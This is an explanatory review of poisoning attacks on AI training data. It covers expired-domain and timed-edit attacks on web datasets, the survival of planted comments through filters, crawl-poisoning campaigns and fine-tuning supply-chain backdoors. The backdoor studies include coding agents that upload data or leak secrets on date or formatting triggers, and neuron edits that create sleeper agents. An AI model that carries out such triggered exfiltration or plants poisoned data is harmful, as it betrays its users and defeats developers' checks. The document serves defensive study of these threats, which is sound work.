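Carlini and colleagues did not poison any data that others could download. Their servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, which makes standard download tools skip the image. The home page of each domain explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody asked for one back. The researchers observed split-view downloads, but they made no edits to Wikipedia, so their frontrunning figures are estimates.

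The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out a split-view attack. Such an attack should leave a domain that has changed owners and now serves different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, one domain matched this pattern; a speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image. Exact file comparison turned up two more candidates, but in both cases the registration had lapsed for a time and the same owner had re-encoded the images.

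LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had saved the original files. The team instead compared numerical summaries of the images and found that 175 million pictures had changed by April 2022 and 183 million by August. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. A small, careful attack could still have escaped them among so many innocent changes. The search covered only two datasets and ended in 2022, so it is good evidence against large, clumsy attacks on those datasets up to that date, but weak evidence against subtler attacks, later ones, or attacks on other datasets.

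Later catalogues have not added a confirmed case. PromptRiskDB, an online list of AI threats, classifies the split-view attack as an exercise, with a date in June 2024. *Anti-AI in the Wild* describes deliberately misleading pages in Common Crawl, but they came from tools that site owners run openly on the web, which requires neither an expired domain nor a timed edit.

### Lists of addresses since 2023

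Dataset publishers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, so that downloaders can discard any file that doesn't match. The symposium's reviewers accepted the paper but complained that the attack works only where this standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade.

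Some datasets did have hashes. LAION-5B's covered only the text of each address and caption, which stays the same when someone swaps the picture. COYO-700M had perceptual hashes, which ignore small changes such as resizing, but an attacker can defeat them with a specially altered image. FaceScrub and PubFig had proper hashes of their contents, but when the team examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, it found only one script per dataset that could check them.

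Since the team contacted the maintainers, CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B have come with hashes of the images themselves, which img2dataset can check. The check is optional, partly because it also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons. In 2023, only 1.1 million of CC-3M's 3.3 million images still matched their hashes. A hash also detects only changes made after it was computed, so if a domain's new owner had already replaced an image by then, the replacement would pass the check.

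Three datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still had no cryptographic hashes, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains. In October 2023, OffSecML, a site about attacks on machine learning, reported after an informal recheck that cheap expired domains were still easy to find in listed datasets.

Some dataset builders avoid the problem by storing copies of the images instead of only links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, and gives as one reason that other people can change what an open-web link leads to. Its images are free of copyright, so it doesn't face the copyright obstacle that other builders do.

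Lists of web addresses without the files therefore remain in use. In *Theia* (2026), researchers rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photographs that its makers released as addresses and labels. They wanted exactly 100,000 intact images, so whenever a download failed, their software tried another address from the remaining 1.7 million. It also rejected partial downloads and error pages served as images. These checks keep out broken files, but a complete, valid photograph from a domain's new owner would pass.

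Large downloads also continue. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) records a new crawl of DataComp, another list of image addresses. By 3 April 2026 the crawler had tried 371.8 million of 940.9 million addresses, and 76.1% of those tried had returned a file. A dead address does not necessarily mean that its domain is for sale, since the site may only have deleted the picture. The caption stays in the dataset even when the link is dead. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of DataComp's largest pool, could still analyse the captions of images that no longer downloaded. A split-view attacker who gains control of a dead address can therefore put a new picture under the old caption.

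The same drift affects text. *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a dataset built from German academic websites and reports an attempt in August 2026 to download a sample of its sources again. Of the PDFs that could still be downloaded, 56% (23% of all PDFs in the sample) were byte-for-byte identical to the archived copies. Yet only 8% of the PDFs produced exactly the same text as before, so text extraction must have given different results for some unchanged files. A developer who compared only the extracted text would have had many false alarms to check and could easily have missed a poisoned page among them.

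None of these later studies measures how many domains an attacker could buy today. People still quote the prices from 2022 and 2023, which may be out of date. Several of the datasets in the original study now have hashes, which protect downloaders who check them. Domains in the other datasets have had three more years to lapse.

### How Wikimedia makes its dumps now

Wikipedia's side of the problem has changed more. On 12 January 2026, Wikimedia staff decided to end the mid-month dump and to publish files from a new system, Dumps 2, alongside the old ones. The decision is recorded in *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the organisation's public task tracker. Users found out when the 20 January dump failed to start. A second entry, *SQL metadata files problem*, confirms that the database files, which used to come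 out on the 1st and the 20th, now come out only on the 1st.

An attacker who wants to time an edit therefore has 12 opportunities a year, down from about 24. How predictable each one is depends on which file a dataset builder uses.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* directs visitors to the new exports and marks the old XML dumps, which contain the text of the pages, as deprecated. One of the old files, pages-articles, holds the current text of the articles. When a user wrote that several tools depend on this file, a staff member replied that there was no plan to remove it from the old system. If that system still copies articles in order of their numbers, the 2022 prediction method should still work for this file.

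The new exports are made from a central table rather than by reading the live encyclopedia page by page. A pipeline collects edits as they happen, and a batch job combines them with older data in the table, according to a design note on Wikimedia Phabricator. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes how staff then produce the public files from such a table. A companion table holds only the latest version of every page, and updating it each day involves processing about 25 terabytes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*.

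With this design, an attacker can no longer use an article's place in the queue to work out when it will be copied. The attack may not be any harder, though, because the attacker needs to learn only one time if the table includes every page's text up to a single regular cut-off. The difficulty depends heavily on how long the pipeline waits before accepting an edit and how it handles edits that are reverted during that wait. Wikimedia's stated reasons for the new system are reliability and lower computing costs. The record of the January decision mentions neither of the defences that Carlini and colleagues suggested, which were a random copying order and a waiting period for review. Their 6.5% figure applies to the old process, so the new one needs to be measured separately.

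Large companies may not use the public dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (January 2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, alongside Google, as partners of the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service. The service offers regularly updated snapshots and single articles on demand. When a customer fetches an article on demand, an outsider can't use a monthly dump schedule to predict when it will be copied, but the customer can still receive a bad edit that nobody has removed yet.

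An edit does not have to be timed if nobody wants to remove it. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that improves coverage of animal welfare, influence language models. The edits are factual, follow Wikipedia's policies, and have survived ordinary editorial review. Few people would call this an attack, but a more cynical group could use the same patient approach. Faster review of vandalism would not stop it, because each edit would be acceptable on its own.

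### Official guidance

Government agencies have addressed both attacks by name. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on AI data security on 22 May 2025, according to its press release (NSA, 2025). It wrote the document with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) describes split-view and frontrunning poisoning as "reasonably straightforward" and advises anyone who trains on web-scale data to treat them as viable threats. For datasets distributed as lists of URLs, it recommends providing content hashes, verifying the data at download, and having the maintainer periodically check for changes. For sites such as Wikipedia, it recommends copying pages in random order or holding edits for review before releasing a snapshot.

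The guidance contains no original measurements, and its figures of $60, $1,000 and 6.5% all come from Carlini and colleagues. The agencies write that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia, which makes the figure sound like a maximum. In the original paper, it is a cautious estimate of how much an attacker could poison with one attempt per article if Wikipedia had no rate limits or bans, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

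The agencies are strictest about material that comes straight from a web crawl, which has no trusted original to hash and no moderator reviewing changes. They advise organisations that can't check such data themselves not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. They concede that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering it.

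## Do comments and hostile pages on the open web survive into training data?

Leaving a comment under a blog post is easier than split-view poisoning, which requires buying a domain, or frontrunning, which requires predicting when a copying job will reach an article. If a crawler saves the page, it usually saves the comment too, and the commenter doesn't need to know who will use the crawl or when. But most of what a crawler saves is never used to train a model. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI kept roughly one web document in eighty.

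Graf and colleagues estimated in July 2026 how often planted text would survive into training data. They applied their method, HalfLife, to comments and advertisements, which outsiders can place on pages they do not own.

### Three hurdles

Planted text must first get onto a page. The crawler must then save it, and the program that reduces a web page to plain text must keep it. Finally, the page has to pass the developer's filters. The chance of clearing all three hurdles is a product:

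*P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)*

For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they took saved copies of pages, replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers, and ran the text extractor that the Allen Institute used for Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. The team posted nothing on real websites. They set up private sites running WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and confirmed that a posted comment appears in both the page's code and the extracted text.

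The third factor covers the filters that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. The simple rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the English check 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of the remainder:

*0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%*

Out of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 have comments, and planted text would survive extraction on 2,445 of them. The simple rules cut that to 704 pages, the English check to 284 and the quality classifier to 134, which is 0.13% of the 100,000. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference.

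The page around a comment seems to matter more than the comment itself, because the filters score whole documents. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. One comment that passed every filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

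### What 0.13% means

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of a curated dataset. It also assumes an attacker who comments on every page with a comment section.

For an attacker who targets fewer pages, 0.13% is better understood as the chance of success on a random page. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found enough for a backdoor, would mean trying roughly 190,000 pages. But most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker can skip them. On pages with comments, the chance is 71.9% of 5.5%, or about one in 25.

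There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. The 3.4% counts all pages where the team detected comments, even if a stranger cannot add one. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 23% of pages with comments had a form that worked without an account. If those pages are otherwise typical of pages with comments, the overall chance for someone who creates no accounts falls to about 0.03%. This correction is rough because the page totals in that count do not match those in the main text. Spam filters and moderators, which are hard to detect from a saved copy of a page, would also remove some comments.

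The sample also consists of pages the crawler had already visited. The crawler captures a new comment only if it returns to the page while the comment is still there, and the formula has no factor for the chance of that happening.

### Advertisements and rewriting

An advertiser can also put text on thousands of other people's pages by buying space through an automated exchange, but Graf and colleagues found that this text does not reach Common Crawl. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills by running a script when someone opens the page. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

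Some crawlers do run them, so the team revisited 10,000 pages with one that did. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code rather than anything an advertiser wrote. The test left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner approves individually, which may well appear as ordinary text.

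After filtering, some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step on four kinds of planted text, using pages that had already passed the filters. Random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and answers that just repeated the question survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%.

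The fourth kind paired harmful answers with a trigger phrase. The harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, so paraphrasing would break most copies of the backdoor but leave most of the harmful text in the corpus. The paraphrasing model was instructed only to write high-quality English in the style of Wikipedia, not to check whether claims were true.

### A bias that mostly washed out

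Graf and colleagues tested whether planted claims change a model by training language models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They used three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured the first company, 20 in each of three formats. Each poisoned model's training data included 40 exchanges for one pair.

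They then tested which of two versions of a statement each model rated more likely. The statements were not in the training data, and the two versions differed only in which company came out ahead. A neutral model would assign the higher probability to the version favoring the attacker's company about half the time. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time when trained on clean data and 71.5% of the time when 0.1% of its training tokens were planted.

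The team then fine-tuned all the models on ordinary chat and safety data with nothing planted in it. The table gives the shift towards the attacker's company, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest models.

| Planted share of tokens | 65M, before fine-tuning | 65M, after | 1.3B, before fine-tuning | 1.3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
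| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

After fine-tuning, 2.6 points of the largest model's 19-point shift remained. That is small compared with the variation among the clean fine-tuned models, whose scores ranged from 51.3% to 56.5% depending on size. The table's figures come from exchanges with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a developer could easily filter out. Most real comments would have no such labels. Planted text without them shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and by −0.3 points afterwards.

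The 0.1% in this experiment is a share of tokens, so it is not comparable to the 0.13% of pages. If every page had 1,000 words and 0.13% of pages carried a 38-word comment, the comments would make up only 0.005% of the text. The two lower rates in the table are therefore the realistic ones. At those rates, the largest model still shifted by 11 to 19 points before fine-tuning.

The lowest rate affected the largest model far more than the smallest. One likely reason is that the team scaled training text with model size, at about 40 tokens per parameter. At 0.001%, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens and the smallest on about 26,000. There were only 40 planted exchanges, so each must have appeared hundreds of times in the largest model's training data. That much repetition would be hard for a comment campaign to match.

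All five models are tiny by current standards. The effect weakened after fine-tuning, and more so in the larger models, which is mildly reassuring. But a trend across five small models is weak evidence about commercial systems, which are fine-tuned for far longer. The inclusion estimate is similarly limited because it comes from one open pipeline, and Graf and colleagues note that the big laboratories may crawl and filter differently. They also expect languages with less text online to be easier targets, since the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the total.

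### Poison Fountain

Some people are already openly trying to poison crawls. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described a project launched in January 2026 that asks website owners to put hidden links on their pages. The links lead AI crawlers to an endless supply of faulty text and code. The project's website reads, "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind it work for major American AI companies, but no one appears to have confirmed this. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research showing that a small amount of malicious data can be enough.

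The project works only if websites join, crawlers collect the material and filters fail to remove it. When it launched, Landymore thought it was unclear whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. Zhang and colleagues have since made measurements that partly answer that question.

Researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About 68% contained a false statement, a misused or invented programming function, or broken logic. One was a fluent report of a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. The annotators found no errors in the other third, so a good deal of the "poison" may be harmless.

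Common Crawl, a public crawl that gathers around two billion pages a month, stored only 14 Poison Fountain documents between January and June 2026, all from the developer's own address. Zhang and colleagues found one independent website serving the material, but Common Crawl had no record of that site. The campaign's own forum is not evidence of a mass movement either, because the developer had written more than half of its posts.

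The true number could be higher, because AI companies run their own crawlers and do not publish what they collect. The service also writes a new text for every request, so researchers cannot search a finished dataset for a fixed passage.

### What the filters did with it

Zhang and colleagues then ran the faulty text through their own reconstructions of the filters behind three public pretraining datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. For comparison, they did the same with unfiltered crawl pages and real technical documentation, which much of Poison Fountain's text imitates. They also tested Common Crawl's captures from Nepenthes, one of the mazes that site owners set for AI crawlers. The table shows the share of each that survived.

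| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes maze | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's survival ranges from one document in a thousand to one in two, depending on the pipeline. This is a good reason not to carry Graf and colleagues' 5.5% over to any other developer's filters. (Poison Fountain beats the unfiltered pages partly because only 28% of those are in English.)

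The low survival rates offer limited reassurance, because none of the filters rejected a document for being wrong. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, and genuine documentation failed that rule even more often. DCLM-baseline removed nearly all the faulty text, but also nearly all the genuine documentation.

Whether a page survives filtering can depend more on its punctuation than on whether it makes sense. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a blogger's crawler trap, filled its pages with generated nonsense, and found that 91.9% of the pages survived FineWeb's filters. When they removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, survival fell to 16.4%.

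Faulty code passed filtering more often than faulty text. It passed the filters of StarCoder2, a model trained on public code, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary GitHub files. But StarCoder2's training data came from code repositories, so the test shows only what would happen after someone uploaded the faulty code to one.

Zhang and colleagues found only one maze page in two of FineWeb's crawls, which together hold more than 443 million documents, and it came from Nepenthes. The page included a remark about the Red Sox being "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. Its timestamp matches Common Crawl's capture to the second, so there is little doubt about its origin.

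Any model trained on that part of FineWeb could have learned from the page, but one page of babble among hundreds of millions is unlikely to have had a noticeable effect. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the material, but they ran documents from three published poisoning attacks, already known to work on models, through the same filters. The poisoned documents survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the rates for their clean versions.

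### The president and the rabies

A Reddit group devoted to feeding false stories to AI systems has had more publicity. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), published in August, reported that it had 46,000 followers after seven months. The article calls the group r/poison, but a Reddit spokesperson quoted in it calls it r/poisonai. The group's best-known false story is that Donald Trump died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo presented this as fact when users asked whether the president was dead.

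The evidence suggests that the story did not enter a model's training data, although two accounts could imply that it did. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model had "absorbed and regurgitated" the story. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, described the group as feeding misinformation into AI models and judged that it had succeeded.

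The false answer came from DuckDuckGo's Search Assist. According to the company's help pages, this feature scans the web for relevant content, writes a short answer from it and links to one or two sources. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the rabies answer cited a fabricated article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. The press had reported the story by 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death, which is very little time for new text to pass through a crawl, a training run and a product release.

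Leading chatbots picked up an earlier hoax even faster, within 24 hours. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist responsible, who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and ranked himself first among technology reporters. Despite the post's title, the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up rather than learned it in training, because the delay was so short.

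404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers research in which a short snippet in a single comment was enough to make AI search tools produce spam. Such a comment only has to appear in the search results for a relevant question, whereas one meant to poison training data has to pass every filter, and its effect then has to survive fine-tuning.

The rabies posts could still end up in a training set. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts are clearly satire. A human reader would probably agree, but none of the filters that Zhang and colleagues tested checks for satire.

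## How can an outsider reach fine-tuning data?

For fine-tuning, a developer picks the datasets, hires the people who rate answers and sets the practice tasks, so an outsider can reach the data only through a dataset, rater or task the developer has already chosen. In pretraining, by contrast, an outsider can post a comment under a blog post, which gets into the training set only if a crawler finds it and several filters let it pass.

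*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of such choices. The researchers used three stages to fine-tune an agent that carries out requests by typing commands into a terminal. The agent first learned to imitate worked examples, a mixture of general instructions, reasoning problems, terminal tasks and safe replies that people had preferred. It then learned from pairs of answers, each labelled to show which one a person preferred. Finally, it attempted terminal tasks whose results a program could check, and the training rewarded success.

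Hu and colleagues describe fine-tuning data as "usually privately curated and safe". But they took the preference data and the terminal tasks from collections that other researchers had published, so a developer can curate data privately and still depend on outside sources. Developers may also use their customers' conversations, the output of other models, or a whole model that someone else trained.

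| Material | Who can write to it | Closest counterpart in security |
|---|---|---|
| Public instruction sets | Anyone whose dataset developers adopt | Sample feeds that vendors exchange |
| Human ratings | People the developer or a contractor hires | Verdicts from outside analysts |
| User conversations and feedback | Any user | Files from customers' machines |
| Recordings of agents at work | Anyone who controls a site or tool the agent uses | Files from download sites |
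| Other models' output | Whoever runs the other model or handles its output | Verdicts copied from a rival's engine |
| Downloaded checkpoints | Whoever trained and published the model | Bought-in detection engines |

### Public instruction sets

An instruction set is a collection of requests paired with good answers. Anyone can publish one on a site such as Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. To plant a backdoor, an attacker publishes a set in which some requests contain a trigger and the answers to those requests do what the attacker wants.

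Unlike someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal, a person who writes an instruction set also controls the label, because they write both the request and the answer.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports success rates above 90% for early experiments with instruction-tuning backdoors, using very little injected text. TrojanPuzzle, another early attack, planted its material in public code repositories. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a coding assistant trained on this material would recommend insecure code when completing particular function calls.

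*Poison with Style*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used a trigger that is much harder to notice. The model learned to insert security flaws when the code it was given had a certain layout, of the kind an editor plug-in applies automatically. It did so 95% of the time and performed almost normally otherwise. Neither safety prompts nor protective fine-tuning stopped it. The attacker doesn't need to deliver the trigger, because programmers who use a plug-in that produces this layout supply it themselves.

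That 95% describes a model already trained on the poisoned data, and it doesn't measure how often a developer would adopt a stranger's dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments survive, but there is no comparable estimate for this channel.

Security vendors face a similar problem with the sample feeds they exchange, through which crafted files reached AV-Test's test set. Instruction sets also spread, since people merge them, trim them and publish the result under a new name. A developer can freeze one version of a dataset and spend weeks inspecting it, whereas a vendor that held back its continuous feed for inspection would fall behind on new malware. But the developer has nothing like the seventy verdicts that come with a file from VirusTotal.

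### Ratings and conversations

Developers use human ratings to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. They commonly first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A malicious rater could choose the harmful answer whenever the request contained a trigger, and choose honestly otherwise.

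The survey of generative AI threats reports that poisoned ratings of this kind can create a universal jailbreak backdoor. A jailbreak gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. With a universal backdoor, the model helps with any harmful request when the trigger is present, including requests that no rater saw. Poisoning an instruction set with one fixed answer has a narrower effect, because the model only learns to give that answer.

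An attacker has to get hired as a rater before submitting any ratings. The developer can record which account made each choice and give the same pair of answers to several raters. A dishonest rater is therefore more like a corrupt employee than an anonymous uploader.

Users can reach fine-tuning data without being hired. Chat services often have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a developer can train on the clicks or on the conversations. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an old example of what users can do to a system that learns from them. Developers can now select and review conversations before training on them, so Tay is poor evidence of how easy such an attack would be today.

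Files from customers' machines are the nearest equivalent to users' conversations and ratings, and they are easier to check. A vendor can analyse a file without relying on the customer's opinion and can count how many other machines have it, as Batchelder and Jia did with the doctored files of 2013. Most conversations happen only once, so there are no copies to count, and a thumbs-up is an opinion that a laboratory can't test. But one user's ratings are a tiny part of the whole, so an attacker would probably need many accounts and would have to make them look unrelated.

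### Recordings of agents, and answers from other models

Developers also fine-tune agents on recordings, or traces, of agents using websites, operating systems and other tools. A study posted on the website of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, showed that someone who altered 5% of the traces could teach an agent to leak confidential user information whenever a web page or tool displayed a trigger.

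An attacker might not have to alter the dataset directly, because a page that the agent visits during collection becomes part of the recorded trace. But the owner of a single website among thousands would reach far fewer than 5% of the traces, so this route would work only if a much smaller share were enough.

An automatic check on the result may not help much, because a program that tests only whether the agent completed its task will accept a trace in which the agent also ran a harmful command.

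Another common source is a larger model, the teacher, whose answers a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, generated training examples with a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and attacked two smaller versions, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Anyone who can edit the teacher's output before it reaches the student can poison the student. A backdoor in the teacher itself seems less likely to pass to the student, since the teacher behaves normally without the trigger and most of its answers would be clean.

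A student model can also learn its teacher's mistakes, whether or not anyone planted them. Similarly, other antivirus engines repeated Kaspersky's wrong name for Panda's test program.

### Microsoft's study of coding agents

Backdoors matter more in a coding agent than in a chatbot, because the agent runs commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) describes how attackers could hijack coding agents through the supply chain for post-training, meaning the material that developers bring in after pretraining. The researchers, from Microsoft's Defender Research group and its AI Red Team, discuss poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a trained model. Either can trigger remote code execution, in which the attacker's commands run on the user's computer.

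Giorgio Severi, who led the 2020 work on backdoors in malware classifiers, also co-wrote the study. The 2020 backdoor made a detector overlook a file, but the attacker still had to get that file onto the victim's machine and run it. A backdoored coding agent can do more damage because it is already on the machine, often with permission to change files and run programs.

*Kerkoporta*, also from November 2026, shows what researchers have to measure in such an attack. The study used a collection of about 15,000 coding tasks for fine-tuning and ran its tests in three programs that let a model work on a user's files: Claude Code, Codex and Pi. It recorded how often the model issued the attacker's command when the trigger appeared and, separately, how closely that command matched the intended one, since a command with a few wrong characters may do nothing. It also compared the model's scores on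 two ordinary coding benchmarks before and after the poisoning, because a sharp drop would warn the user that something was wrong.

*SilentCall* (2026) used a different trigger, the date. Its training data came from about 9,000 generated software-engineering conversations, each made into two examples. In one, the system's year was earlier than 2026 and the assistant did only what the user asked. In the other, the year was 2026 and the assistant also uploaded data to an outside address. Testing the finished model with an earlier date would not have revealed the uploads.

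Half of those roughly 18,000 examples were poisoned. Someone who slips material into another team's dataset would be very unlikely to reach that share, but the attacker in *SilentCall* trains and publishes the whole model.

### Downloaded checkpoints

Publishing a model takes little more effort than publishing a dataset. Anyone can upload a full set of weights (the model's parameters) or an adapter, a small add-on that changes how an existing model behaves. *SilentCall* assumes that users choose among these uploads by benchmark score and never inspect the weights. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, spent about an hour and less than $100 poisoning an open-weight model, one that anyone can download.

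An attacker may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which describes separate work from *Trained to betray*, reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can make a capable agent obey a hidden trigger. The method requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. It is not data poisoning, and a developer could check every training example without finding it. Microsoft had not seen anyone use it outside the laboratory, according to Kobie (2026) in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

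The code that comes with a model is another risk. Some older file formats for weights can run a program when somebody opens the file, and the survey of generative AI threats cites a real example, the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face. A newer format, SafeTensors, prevents this but doesn't change what the model has learned. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in the model's code. While the victim fine-tunes the model, the code searches the victim's data for random-looking secrets, such as access keys, and prepares the model to reveal them later.

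A security company that licenses a rival's detection engine, like someone who downloads a checkpoint, relies on a product it can't fully inspect and may choose it by test scores. But the company buys from a known firm under a contract and can complain or sue, whereas a checkpoint's uploader may be known only by a username. The failures also differ. A bad engine misjudges files, which customers tend to notice when, for example, their printer stops working, while a backdoored agent can do its assigned work correctly and also run an attacker's command.

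Cryptographic hashes and signatures don't help when the publisher is the attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, likewise argues that provenance records in general improve transparency but cannot establish that a model behaves safely.

Checking the model directly is hard because a backdoored model acts normally almost all the time, as Microsoft acknowledged in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026). That post introduced a scanner for open-weight models and recommended several layers of protection, including a secure pipeline for building models, adversarial testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The neuron edits may be easier to catch, since Microsoft found in November that frontier agents could identify the unusual changes in the weights.

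### Harder to enter, harder to wash out

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to read, at least in part. Spending one minute on each, a reviewer could read 15,000 coding examples in 250 hours. At the same pace, reading the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's training mix would take about 6,000 years without a break. Large developers have fine-tuning sets much bigger than 15,000 examples, but they usually know where each part came from and can drop a source they distrust.

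A reviewer would catch some attacks more easily than others. Anyone who reads the commands in the *SilentCall* examples can see the extra upload. In *Poison with Style*, the trigger is ordinary formatting, so a reviewer would have to spot the security flaw itself in code that otherwise looks good.

One poisoned example in a fine-tuning dataset of 15,000 has about 210,000 times the share of one document among Olmo 3's 3.15 billion. The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share, though, as Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents suggests. Fine-tuning data also makes formatting easier for an attacker. Someone who plants text on the web doesn't know how a developer will lay out conversations between user and model, but a fine-tuning dataset already marks who is speaking, and the developer's software converts all the examples, including the poisoned ones, to the right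 layout.

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias that Graf and colleagues had planted in their largest model. If the poison is added in the final fine-tuning stage, no later training follows that could remove it. Poison added in an earlier stage is followed by some training, but that training can't be relied on to remove it. Hu and colleagues found that pretraining backdoors survived in their agents, and Microsoft cites Anthropic experiments in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

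Deliberately removing a backdoor may work better. In August 2026 Huang and colleagues studied whether defenders can remove one from a tool-using agent without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), a blog post about their 115 experiments, calls the results encouraging but incomplete.

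## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

One poisoned file or web page among millions will rarely change what a model learns. There are two simple possibilities for how the amount an attacker needs scales with the size of the training set.

Collecting more data makes a vendor safer if an attacker must poison a fixed share of it, but not if a fixed number of poisoned files is enough. Suppose 6,000 poisoned files can plant a backdoor in a malware detector trained on 600,000 files. If the attack depends on that 1% share, the attacker would need 600,000 poisoned files for a detector trained on 60 million. If it depends on the number, 6,000 would still be enough, and the larger collection may even help the attacker because it usually draws on more sources that strangers can add files to.

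Researchers can tell these rules apart only by keeping the number of poisoned items the same while changing the amount of clean data. They have done this for language models, but the earlier malware experiments had other aims.

### Marked goodware

Severi and colleagues tested their backdoor on EMBER's 600,000 labelled training programs. They attacked the detector released with EMBER, which adds up the scores of 100 small decision trees, and a four-layer neural network detector. To find features for the trigger, they used SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature pushes a model towards one verdict or the other.

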